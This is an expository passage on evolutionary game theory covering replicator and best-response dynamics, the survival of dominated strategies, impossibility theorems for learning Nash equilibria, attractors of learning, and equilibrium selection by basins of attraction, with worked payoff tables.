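Small changes to the replicator and best-response dynamics can also let an inferior strategy survive. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of scissors to an identical twin stays constant, so making the twin even slightly worse slowly eliminates it. But the worse twin can survive if players use the replicator's imitation rule with weight 9/10 and the Smith rule with weight 1/10, in a game where a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −1.1. Under the logit rule with very little noise, the share of a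 slightly worse twin repeatedly approaches 2/7, because scissors peaks at 4/7 on the corresponding Shapley triangle and the twins split that share almost evenly.

Hofbauer and Sandholm accept the objection that nobody would use a strategy they knew to be dominated, but they reply that people in a large, complicated game may not know every strategy's payoff in every state. They add that people are most likely to rely on simple rules in such games.

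*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* obtains a more extreme result by replacing a strategy's expected payoff in the replicator equation, Σ aᵢₖyₖ, with Σ aᵢₖ ln yₖ. The model describes a player who treats each strategy as a hypothesis about the opponent and scores it by a log-likelihood. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so larger payoffs now count against a strategy, and a strictly dominant strategy dies out along every interior path. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation might give each player 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 5 while the other player gets 0. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, defection leads by 1.5 in expected payoff, but cooperation leads by 2.1 in the new score. The same change leads players to mutual defection in games where cooperation is dominant, so it does not explain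 cooperation in general.

This does not contradict the elimination theorem, because a strategy that is dominant in the payoff table is no longer dominant in the score that determines growth. The model suggests that the two kinds of learner can be told apart by how long their loops take in matching pennies. Under the logarithmic score, every loop takes π (about 3.1) units of time, whereas under expected payoffs, larger loops take longer.

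### Could another rule always reach equilibrium?

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed dozens of dynamics, often hoping to reach Nash equilibrium, but have typically proved convergence only for special classes of games. Three impossibility theorems, each placing different restrictions on the rule, explain why a better one is hard to find.

Hofbauer and Swinkels (1996) assumed that the population always moves towards a better reply to its current state, except at Nash equilibria and rest points of the replicator dynamic. They also assumed that the rule varies continuously with the payoffs. As Hofbauer and Sigmund report, there are families of games, each with a single interior equilibrium, in which every such rule fails for an open set of payoffs and an open set of starting states. One game from this work has four strategies:

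| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | −1 | ε |
| **2** | ε | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **3** | −1 | ε | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | −1 | ε | 0 |

When ε is zero, this is a potential game with potential −(x₁x₃ + x₂x₄). The potential is highest when the population uses only one strategy or two neighbouring ones, counting 4 and 1 as neighbours. These states are all equilibria, and they form a closed loop that attracts most paths. If ε is slightly positive, each strategy beats the one before it, and the only equilibrium is now an even split between all four. But by continuity, most paths still end up near the loop, far from the even split.

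Continuity across games is essential here, because it excludes better-reply rules tailored to the equilibrium of a single game.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell dropped the assumption that players move towards better replies. Their 2003 theorem concerns uncoupled dynamics, in which each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current mixed strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. The rule must be smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and use no memory beyond the current strategies. They also require small deviations from equilibrium to shrink exponentially. No such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. The replicator dynamic is uncoupled, and so is almost any rule for players who do not know each other's payoffs.

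In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) allow players to know all the payoffs and even to move towards worse replies. They require only that the motion is continuous and that the current mixed strategies determine all later ones. But they ask for a strong kind of convergence, defined in terms of chain recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if the dynamic can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps, so every rest point and every state on a cycle is chain recurrent. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous dynamical system on a closed, bounded space approaches its chain recurrent states and has a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere else. Milionis and colleagues therefore ask whether the chain recurrent states can be exactly the Nash equilibria.

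For the following game, which comes from Kohlberg and Mertens, they cannot be:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game's equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The space of all mixed strategy pairs has no holes, so a continuous motion cannot draw all of it into a thin band around the loop without tearing a hole in it. Under any continuous rule, play from some states must therefore cycle, rest at a point that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

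This game depends on exact ties, and Milionis and colleagues show that nondegenerate games do have a suitable dynamic. It moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total that players could gain by deviating. But someone has to compute the equilibrium first, and learning was supposed to make that unnecessary. Ties matter less for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. For a set of games with positive volume, no continuous dynamic has the approximate equilibria, and only those, as its chain recurrent states. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their numerical results cover ε up to about 0.09.

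Neither of the last two theorems covers random rules. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that some uncoupled rules with random experimentation almost surely reach approximate equilibria. These rules search by trial and error, so the result offers little support for the idea that ordinary adjustment leads to equilibrium.

### Attractors instead of equilibria

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that the outcomes of learning, rather than Nash equilibria, should define the solution of a game. The natural candidates are attractors, sets of states that the dynamic does not leave and that all nearby paths approach at a uniform rate. Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested looking for attractors with the preference graph, which resembles the best-response graph but has an arrow for every switch that raises a player's payoff, not only the best one. A sink component of this graph is a set of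 pure profiles in which arrows lead from each profile to every other, directly or indirectly, and none lead out. Every game has at least one. A strict equilibrium is a sink component with one profile, and the six-step cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games are also sink components.

The content of a sink component is the set of mixed states that put positive probability only on its profiles. Researchers hoped that these contents would be exactly the attractors of the replicator dynamic, which would make attractors easy to compute and independent of payoff sizes. Biggar and Shames (2023) proved this for two-player zero-sum games in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*. It is also true whenever a sink component consists of all combinations of some subset of each player's actions. Biggar and Shames (2025) report in *Preference graphs* that such a block of profiles is asymptotically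 stable if and only if no arrow leads out of it. In every game, each attractor contains at least one sink component, so the replicator dynamic has finitely many attractors.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that the full conjecture is false. One of their examples contains a smaller game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and all receive 1 if an odd number of them choose 1 and nothing otherwise. If all three start on 0, any single switch to 1 reaches a profile that nobody wants to leave, so no path of arrows leads to all three choosing 1. But if all three choose 1 with the same small probability w, the replicator equation is

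dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so the probability rises to 1/2, and from just above 1/2 it continues to 1. An attractor that contains the profile where all choose 0 must therefore also contain the one where all choose 1. In the full game these two profiles belong to different sink components, so one attractor contains both. They call the profile where all choose 0 a local source, a state in the sink component from which the dynamic moves play away into mixtures that the graph does not record.

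For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou found a condition on payoffs that rules out such escapes. It concerns two-by-two blocks of the game with three profiles in the sink component and one outside it. At the profile diagonally opposite the outside one, each player has a gain, possibly negative, from being the only one to switch to the other strategy in the block. If the sum of the two gains is never positive, the content of the component is an attractor. In Shapley's game, the profile (A, A) is opposite the outside profile (C, B). Switching to C lowers the row player's payoff by 1, and switching to B raises the column player's payoff by 1, so the sum is zero and the condition holds.

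*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a sink component that is a simple cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic, for any payoffs and any number of players. The arrows alone therefore explain Shapley's and Jordan's cycles. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, study follow-the-regularised-leader rules, the family that includes the replicator dynamic. They prove that if a game has no ties and better replies can always lead to a pure equilibrium, the smallest attractors under the smooth rules in this family are exactly the strict equilibria. These conditions hold in most games that have many players, few actions per player and a pure equilibrium.

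They also construct a game with three players and two actions each in which seven of the eight profiles form the only sink component. Its content is three faces of a cube. At the corner directly above the missing profile, the third player would get a lower payoff by switching down to it. But when the other two players mix about evenly, switching down raises the third player's average payoff, so nearby paths leave the three faces. This happens under every rule in the family, even when every action is in use at the start. They also give four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff, yet whose paths converge to different faces.

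Abbadi and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses payoffs and works for any number of players. For each pair of profiles, one inside a set and one outside it, the test adds up what every player would gain by switching alone to their part of the outside profile. If no sum is positive and no arrow leads out of the set, the set's content is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. The test is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody yet has a complete description of the attractors. It is also unknown whether every sink component whose content is not an attractor contains a local source, once mixed states count as possible sources.

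Even a correctly identified attractor can rule out very little. In matching pennies, the arrows connect all four profiles in a cycle, so the only attractor is the whole square of mixed strategies, which excludes nothing. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a two-by-three game in which a dominated action disappears along every interior path, yet the only attractor is again the entire game. This happens because an attractor's definition requires nearby paths to converge at a uniform rate, and paths that start close enough to the boundary can take arbitrarily long to lose the dominated action.

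## With several stable equilibria, which one does a given start lead to?

In a two-by-two coordination game, both strict equilibria are attractors, and almost every start leads to one or the other. Asymptotic stability guarantees that each has a basin of attraction, but the basin can be very small. If a share in a stag is worth 3.01 and a hare is worth 3, all-stag is asymptotically stable, but the population reaches it only if more than about 99.7 per cent of hunters start on stag. The speed of the final approach doesn't indicate the size of the basin either. Under the best-response dynamic, small deviations shrink as e^(−t) near both equilibria of the original stag hunt, although hare's basin is three times the size of stag's.

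The same problem arises outside game theory, in systems with several stable states such as power grids and the Amazon rainforest. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues argue that the usual stability tests are too local for such systems, and propose measuring a state's stability by the volume of its basin of attraction.

Suppose one population plays a symmetric two-strategy game with two strict equilibria, and let a₁ and a₂ be the losses from deviating alone from equilibria 1 and 2. Strategy 1 has the higher payoff when its share x satisfies a₁x > a₂(1 − x), so the basins meet at the mixed equilibrium, x = a₂/(a₁ + a₂), and strategy 1's basin has length a₁/(a₁ + a₂). This is more than half exactly when a₁ > a₂, which is also when equilibrium 1 is risk-dominant. The risk-dominant equilibrium therefore has the larger basin under any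 rule that increases the share of the strategy with the higher payoff.

### The boundary between two basins

With two pools, the state is a point in a square, and the boundary between basins of attraction is a curve. The curve's position depends on how fast each pool moves, so we need a specific rule to locate it. Under the replicator dynamic, a conserved quantity gives the curve exactly.

Let x and y be the shares of the two pools using strategy 1. Players in the first pool lose a₁ or a₂ by deviating alone from the two equilibria, and players in the second lose b₁ or b₂. Strategy 1 then has a payoff advantage of α = a₁y − a₂(1 − y) in the first pool and β = b₁x − b₂(1 − x) in the second. Under the replicator dynamic, ln x changes at the rate (1 − x)α and ln(1 − x) at the rate −xα. The sum b₂ ln x + b₁ ln(1 − x) therefore changes at the rate

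[b₂(1 − x) − b₁x]α = −αβ.

By the same calculation, a₂ ln y + a₁ ln(1 − y) also changes at the rate −αβ. The difference between the two sums is therefore constant along every path:

b₂ ln x + b₁ ln(1 − x) − a₂ ln y − a₁ ln(1 − y).

Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, uses an equivalent constant to find the boundary. A path on the boundary leads to neither strict equilibrium, so it converges to the mixed one. The constant must therefore have the same value along the path as at the mixed equilibrium. Two curves through the mixed equilibrium meet this condition. On one curve, paths move away from the mixed equilibrium towards the strict equilibria. The other curve is the boundary, where one pool is above its threshold and the other pool is below its own.

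In the stag hunt, the condition becomes x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y). The diagonal x = y satisfies it, but paths on the diagonal move away from the mixed equilibrium. The other solution gives these points on the boundary:

| Stag share in the first pool | Stag share the second pool must exceed to reach all-stag |
|---|---|
| **80%** | 69.5% |
| **90%** | 54.2% |
| **95%** | 42.0% |
| **99%** | 23.3% |

Under the replicator dynamic, two pools that start at 90 and 60 per cent stag end at all-stag, because the second pool passes 75 per cent before the first falls below it. The same start leads to all-hare under the best-response dynamic. *Basins of Attraction* constructs three-strategy games in which the basins under the two dynamics barely overlap.

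Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the areas of the basins of attraction for a stag hunt with losses of 1 and 2. Hare's basin covers (9 + 2√3π)/27 of the square, or about 73.6 per cent, compared with two-thirds in one population. For the original stag hunt, with losses of 1 and 3, the same kind of integral gives 1/4 + 3π/16, or about 83.9 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in one population. Stag does worse with two populations because it needs a high share in both or an extremely high share in one, which seldom happens when the two shares are drawn independently.

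### When one side has more at stake

The losses can also differ between the two sides. In this game, each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 12, 3 |

Both players want to coordinate, but the row player prefers B and the column player prefers A. The product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 56 at A and 36 at B, so A is risk-dominant.

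Suppose both pools start evenly split between A and B. B earns row players 2 more than A, and A earns column players 2 more than B, so row players start switching to B and column players to A, equally fast at first. Row players will turn back to A once more than 60 per cent of the column pool uses it, and column players will turn to B once fewer than 30 per cent of the row pool uses A. A's share has to rise only ten percentage points in the column pool to reach the first threshold, but fall twenty in the row pool to reach the second. The first threshold is therefore crossed first, and everyone ends up with A.

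Now multiply the row player's payoffs by five. Best responses and risk dominance stay the same, but the row pool moves five times as fast. It falls below 30 per cent before the column pool reaches 60, and everyone ends up with B. Integrating the area under each boundary curve shows that the basins change too:

| | Original payoffs | Row player's payoffs times five |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-dominant equilibrium** | A | A |
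| **Equilibrium reached from an even split** | A | B |
| **Basin of A** | About 54% | About 47% |
| **Basin of B** | About 46% | About 53% |

Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare risk dominance with two criteria based on replicator dynamics. They call an equilibrium centroid dominant if the replicator path from the centre of the state space, where every strategy has an equal share, converges to it. They call it basin dominant if it has the largest basin of attraction. In the second version of the game, A is risk dominant, but B is both centroid dominant and basin dominant.

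Zhang and Hofbauer prove that an equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and centroid dominant has the largest basin, and that the equilibrium with the largest basin has at least one of these two properties. For a fixed ratio of the two sides' payoff scales, the mixed equilibrium determines the outcome under all three criteria, and each criterion divides the square of possible mixed equilibria with a downward-sloping curve. Both results hold because the curve for basin dominance always lies between the other two, so a game on the same side of both outer curves is also on that side of the middle one.

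This is useful because centroid dominance is much easier to check than basin dominance. It only requires comparing the conserved quantity at the centre and at the mixed equilibrium, whereas basin dominance requires computing an area that has no general formula. If the two easy criteria disagree, the theorem doesn't determine which one matches the largest basin, but in Zhang's simulations centroid dominance usually did.

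The three criteria always agree if the losses add up to the same total on each side. In the example, B's basin approaches 60 per cent as the row player's payoffs grow without limit, because the row pool then adjusts fully before the column pool moves. Basin size under the replicator dynamic therefore reflects how quickly each side adjusts as well as its preferences. A modeller who cannot compare payoffs between the two sides cannot choose among these answers.

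### Bounds and averages in potential games

The boundary is harder to describe for other payoffs, but the basins' sizes can still be bounded. Panageas and Piliouras consider a game that gives both players 1 if they coordinate on the first strategy, *w* if they coordinate on the second, and nothing otherwise, where *w* is at least 1. They bound the basins by measuring the areas of polygons that replicator paths cannot leave. The second equilibrium's basin covers at least *w*/(*w* + 1) of the square, and the first's covers at least 2/(*w* + 1)². At *w* = 3, the paths are the same as in the stag hunt, so hare's basin covers between 75 and 87.5 per cent. At *w* = 9, the basin of the second, better equilibrium covers between 90 and 98 per cent.

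They then use basins to predict average outcomes. The usual worst-case measure of a game, the price of anarchy, compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. In this coordination game the worst equilibrium is the mixed one, where each player earns *w*/(*w* + 1) on average, so the ratio is *w* + 1, which grows without limit as *w* increases. If we instead weight each equilibrium by the size of its basin, the best outcome is never more than 1.21 times the average.

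That figure depends on the better equilibrium also being risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the better equilibrium is not risk-dominant and has the smaller basin of attraction. Hunters average a payoff of about 3.16, compared with 4 in the best outcome, so the ratio of best to average payoff is about 1.27.

Weighting equilibria by the size of their basins removes the gap entirely when every bad equilibrium is unstable. Suppose *n* players each choose one of *n* identical machines, and each machine slows down in proportion to its number of players. In the worst equilibrium, everyone chooses at random, and the expected load on the busiest machine grows with *n*. Panageas and Piliouras prove that the starts leading to unstable equilibria have zero volume, and that almost every start ends with one player on each machine.

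Under replicator dynamics, conserved quantities also determine the boundary between basins of attraction when one central player plays a coordination game with many others who don't play one another. The outer players all face the same payoffs, so the differences between their log odds of choosing one action over the other never change. These differences identify the only mixed equilibrium that a given start could converge to, and one more conserved quantity shows which side of the boundary the start is on. An algorithm can therefore predict the outcome without simulating the path.

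### A payoff test for larger games

Larger games do not generally have conserved quantities like these, and Zhang expects no simple formula even for centroid dominance in symmetric coordination games with three strategies. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test that applies to any finite two-player game and can prove that a particular start leads to a chosen strict equilibrium.

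For the row player, X is the smallest value, across all alternative strategies, of the logarithm of the ratio of the target strategy's share to the alternative's share. Y is the same quantity for the column player. If X and Y both grow without limit, play converges to the target.

The value of Y limits how common each of the column player's alternatives can be. F(Y) is the smallest payoff advantage, possibly negative, that the row player's target has over its strongest rival in any column state within those limits. X then rises at a rate of at least F(Y), and Y similarly rises at a rate of at least G(X). Both functions are nondecreasing, so if F(Y) and G(X) are both positive, X and Y keep rising and the target takes over.

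Hirota's test also covers starts where only one of them is positive. Let Y₀ be the value at which F becomes positive and X₀ the value at which G does, and define

E = ∫|G(s)|ds from X₀ to X + ∫|F(s)|ds from Y₀ to Y.

An integral counts as negative if its variable is below the threshold, so one player's shortfall counts against the other's surplus in E. The rate of change of E is at least |G(X)|F(Y) + |F(Y)|G(X). The two terms cancel when F(Y) and G(X) have opposite signs, and both terms are positive when F(Y) and G(X) are both positive. The rate can be negative only if both players are below their thresholds, but then E is already negative. So if E starts above zero, it stays there, and Hirota proves that play then converges to the target. In two-strategy coordination games, these lower bounds are exact, and E = 0 is the boundary curve derived above.

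Hirota's example adds a fourth action, coordination, to rock-paper-scissors. Both players get 2 if both coordinate, and nothing if only one does. If neither does, a win gives 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. At the start, 10 per cent of the row pool coordinates and 70 per cent plays scissors, while 96 per cent of the column pool coordinates. Column players earn 0.2 from coordination and 1.45 from rock, so the share of them who coordinate begins to fall. But row players earn about 1.93 from coordination and no more than 0.07 from anything else. E is about 1.18, which proves that the row pool will switch to coordination soon enough for both pools to end up coordinating. If less than a third of each pool coordinates at the start and the rest divide evenly among rock, paper and scissors, coordination dies out instead.

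A negative E proves nothing, except in two-strategy coordination games, and the test misses most of the basin once there are many actions. Hirota drew 100 random games of each size with at least one strict pure equilibrium, chose one as the target, and tried 2,000 starts in each game. The last column counts starts that pass at least one of 16 versions of the test, which require different margins over different alternatives:

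| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Starts that pass the basic test | Starts that pass any of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| **3** | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| **4** | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| **5** | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| **6** | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The loss comes from assuming the worst about the opponent's mix of alternatives, an assumption that becomes more pessimistic as alternatives are added. The first column is an estimate, because about 30 per cent of the six-action runs had not settled when the simulation stopped.

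The test is more useful partway along a path, because every path that converges to the target eventually passes it. With six actions, half of the converging paths had passed one of the 16 versions of the test by time 19.8, but it took until time 49.0 for half to reach the region where F(Y) and G(X) are both positive.

### Are all starting states equally likely?

Reading a basin's volume as a probability assumes that starts are spread uniformly over the state space. Panageas and Piliouras justify this as a way of assuming nothing about players' initial beliefs. But we could instead assume nothing about each individual's choice. If 1,000 hunters each choose stag or hare by tossing a coin, the population almost certainly starts within a few percentage points of an even split. It then goes to all-hare practically every time, rather than the three-quarters of the time that basin volume predicts.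 Ignorance about individuals therefore supports centroid dominance, and using basin volume requires ignorance about the population's overall share.

The answer also depends on how the modeller lists the strategies. Suppose hare hunters can again use the eastern or western woods, with the same payoff in either. The boundary is still a stag share of 75 per cent, but the state space is now a triangle, and only 1/16 of its area lies above that share. The probability that a uniformly random start leads to stag therefore falls from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent, although splitting hare hunting into two strategies changes nobody's payoff.

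Panageas and Piliouras reply that the uniform distribution is only a default. Their methods work for any distribution of starts, including those in which the two pools' starts are correlated. In the stag hunt, for example, if both pools start with the same share of stag players and that share is uniformly distributed, the probability of reaching all-hare is 75 per cent instead of 83.9. They suggest treating the game as a function that turns a distribution over starts into a distribution over equilibria. This answers the objection, but the choice of equilibrium then depends on what we know about the start. If we know that both pools start near all-stag, we predict all-stag, however small its basin.

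Another defence, used by Menck and colleagues, is that basin volume measures resilience. A population already at an equilibrium is more likely to return after a large shock if the basin is large. This argument requires a distribution of shocks instead of a distribution of starts. If shocks move only a few people at a time, the distance to the basin's boundary matters more than the basin's volume. Models with continual small errors use that distance, and they often favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

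In games with many strategies, researchers usually estimate basins by sampling. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study players who choose computer programs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's code. With eight programs available, the researchers drew 1,000 starting populations uniformly and followed the replicator dynamic from each. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cooperative basin is 99.6 to 100 per cent of starts.

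That interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the effect of choosing a different distribution or set of programs. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent, the share of starts reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent when they added two more programs that reason about whether one player's action implies the other's.

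## Do replicator and best-response dynamics select the same equilibrium?

In a one-population game with two strategies, replicator and best-response dynamics select the same equilibrium unless the population starts with the two payoffs exactly tied or with one strategy missing. From any other starting point, both dynamics raise the share of the strategy that earns more. Since the state can only move along a line, they take it to the same equilibrium.

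In the two-population stag hunt discussed above, the two dynamics reach different equilibria from the same starting point. With one population, they can select different strict equilibria only if the game has at least three strategies. The state can then move in many directions, so the two dynamics can move the population differently even when they agree on which strategy is best.

### A small disagreement

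Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, begin with a game that Haruvy and Stahl had used in experiments:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| **Action 2** | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| **Action 3** | 70 | 25 | 35 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where everyone plays action 2 and one where everyone plays action 3. Action 1 is the best response in more than half of all states, but everyone playing it is not an equilibrium, because action 3 does better against it.

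Under the best-response dynamic, the population reaches all-2 only if action 2 is the best response at the start, which requires x₂ > 3x₁ + x₃. This condition holds in one-eighth of the triangle. From almost everywhere else the population ends at all-3, sometimes after moving towards action 1. Under the replicator dynamic, the basin of all-2 has a curved edge and, by numerical integration, covers just under 20 per cent of the triangle. The two dynamics therefore lead to different equilibria from about 7 per cent of starting states.

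One such start has 1 per cent of the population on action 1, 40 per cent on action 2 and 59 per cent on action 3. The actions earn 42.3, 40.1 and 31.4 respectively. Under the best-response dynamic, players switch to action 1, and once it is common enough, action 3 becomes the best response and takes over. Under the replicator dynamic, action 2 also grows, because it earns more than the average of 35.0. Action 1 has a slightly higher growth rate but starts from only 1 per cent. Action 2 soon becomes more common than action 3, after which it also earns more than action 1, and the population ends at all-2.

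### How the overlap can vanish

Golman and Page then construct a family of three-action games in which this kind of disagreement spreads to almost the whole triangle:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| **Action 2** | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For *N* above 1, everyone playing action 1 is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone playing action 2. Everyone playing action 3 is not an equilibrium, because action 2 earns 2 against action 3. By the theorem, the fraction of starting points from which the two dynamics reach the same equilibrium goes to zero as *N* grows.

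Take *N* = 5 and start with equal shares:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | −1.4 | −39.7 | 0 |
| **Growth rate, best-response dynamic** | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Growth rate, replicator dynamic** | 12.3 | −26.0 | 13.7 |

Best responders first move to action 3, so the shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink together. The payoff to action 2 is 2 − 125x₁, which rises as the share of action 1, x₁, falls. Action 2 becomes the best response once x₁ falls to 1.6 per cent, after about 3.0 units of time, and the population then moves to all-2.

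Under the replicator dynamic, action 2's share collapses to about 0.2 per cent by time 0.1, leaving the rest of the population split almost evenly between actions 1 and 3. Action 1 then earns about 0.4 while action 3 still earns nothing, so action 1 takes over. Action 2 never recovers because it does badly wherever action 1 is common.

The proof for general *N* follows the same two routes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1/N and *N* is greater than 2. Action 1 earns x₁ − Nx₂ − x₃/N, which is negative because Nx₂ exceeds 1. Action 2 earns 2 − N³x₁, which is also negative because it is less than 2 − N². Action 3 is therefore the best response. As the population moves towards it, x₁ and x₂ shrink by the same factor, so x₁ − Nx₂ stays negative and action 1 never becomes the best response. Action 2 becomes the best response once x₁ falls below 2/N³.

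Under the replicator dynamic, the growth rate of action 1 is

(1 − x₁)(x₁ − x₃/N) + x₂[N³x₁ − 2 − N(1 − x₁)].

When x₁ exceeds 1/N, the first term is positive because x₃ is less than 1, and the second is positive because N³x₁ is more than N², which exceeds N + 2. So the share of the population playing action 1 keeps growing until everyone plays it.

The dynamics therefore disagree from every state in which x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1/N. These states cover (1 − 2/N)² of the triangle, which is 36 per cent at *N* = 5 and 96 per cent at *N* = 100. The full set of states from which they disagree is larger. At *N* = 5, it covers about 66 per cent of the triangle, with the best-response dynamic reaching all-2 from 86 per cent of starts and the replicator dynamic reaching all-1 from about 80 per cent.

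### Why the second-best action matters

When all actions have equal shares, action 1 earns the second-highest payoff. Under the best-response dynamic, its users abandon it as fast as the users of action 2 abandon theirs, although action 2 earns far less. The replicator dynamic compares each action's payoff with the average, which action 2 lowers to −13.7, so action 1 grows almost as fast as the best action.

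This is consistent with the theorem of Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) that the time average of a replicator path follows the best-response dynamic with logit noise that fades as 1/*t*. In the example, the replicator population had almost entirely lost action 2 by time 0.1, when the noise level was still 10. Noise of that size outweighs the small payoff gap between actions 1 and 3, but not the gap of 40 or more between action 2 and each of them. By the time the noise has faded, the population is already in another basin of attraction.

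Golman and Page also give a necessary condition for such games. They call a pure equilibrium strategy uniformly evolutionarily stable if its resistance to mutants does not vanish along the family of games, so that it earns more than the average throughout some fixed neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the overlap of its basins under the two dynamics vanishes, the share of states in which it is the initial best response must vanish too. Otherwise the region where it is the best response, which is convex and touches the equilibrium's corner, would overlap the fixed neighbourhood in an area that does not shrink to zero. From that area, best responders go straight to the equilibrium, and the replicator dynamic also reaches it because it cannot leave the neighbourhood once the strategy's share is rising.

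In this family of games, neither equilibrium action is a best response at almost every initial state. Action 1 is the best response in N/(N + 1)² of the triangle, and action 2 only where x₁ is below about 2/N³. From almost every state, people therefore move first towards action 3, which is not an equilibrium, and small differences between the rules accumulate along the way. In the Haruvy–Stahl game, the two equilibrium actions are best responses in 12.5 and 32 per cent of states, so the overlap between the rules' basins of attraction cannot vanish.

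Golman and Page extend the result to broader classes of rules. Replicator dynamics can be replaced by any well-behaved rule under which every action with an above-average payoff gains users, and best-response dynamics by any rule under which all actions below some payoff percentile lose users at the same, fastest rate. But these constructions require some payoffs to grow without limit, and Golman and Page accept that their three-action games are unlikely to arise in the real world.

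### A stag hunt with predators

Their four-action game is easier to recognise:

| | Hare | Stag | Predator | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Stag** | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Predator** | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| **Victim** | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

Hare and stag work as in the ordinary stag hunt. A victim tries to cooperate but fails, which leaves them open to exploitation by predators. Nobody plays predator or victim in equilibrium, but these strategies affect which equilibrium the population reaches.

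With *N* = 5 and equal shares, predators earn 6.25, stag hunters 2.25, hare hunters 2 and victims −6.25. Under the best-response dynamic, everyone who reconsiders becomes a predator, so the shares of victims and stag hunters both shrink. After about 1.1 units of time, predators earn only 2. Stag hunters are then down to 8 per cent of the population and earn 1.4, so everyone who reconsiders switches to hunting hare.

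Under the replicator dynamic, predators gain exactly what victims lose, so these transfers don't affect the average payoff. Stag hunters earn more than twice the average of 1.06, so their share rises until everyone hunts stag. In general, the best-response dynamic reaches all-hare if the share of victims starts above 2/*N*, and the replicator dynamic reaches all-stag if the share of stag hunters starts above 1/*N*. The set of starting points from which both dynamics reach the same equilibrium therefore vanishes again as *N* grows.

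Here the replicator dynamic reaches the equilibrium with the higher payoff (6 rather than 2 when *N* is 5), but in the three-action family it reaches the one with the lower payoff (1 rather than 2). Neither dynamic has a general tendency to reach the higher-payoff equilibrium, because adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix can change which equilibrium has the higher payoff without changing either dynamic's path.

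### When people use both rules

A population that mixes the two rules need not end up where either one would take it. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn’t Add Up*, gives an example with five actions:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | N |
| **Action 2** | ln N | ln N | ln N − N | ln N − N | ln N |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0 |
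| **Action 4** | 1 − 1/N | 1 − 1/N | 1 − 1/N | 1 − 1/N + 1/N² | 1 − 1/N |
| **Action 5** | −N² | −N² | −N² | −N² | −N² |

In Golman's model, people who reconsider their strategy look at one other person. With probability *p*, they use a rule under which the chance of copying that person rises linearly with that person's payoff. Otherwise, they copy only if that person is using a best response. The first rule alone gives the replicator dynamic at a different speed. From interior starting points, the second rule alone follows the paths of the best-response dynamic, also at a different speed.

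As *N* grows, almost every starting point leads to action 2 if everyone copies only best responses, to action 3 if everyone uses the replicator rule, and to action 4 under any fixed mixture of the two. If *N* is large enough, even a 1 per cent chance of using the other rule changes the outcome.

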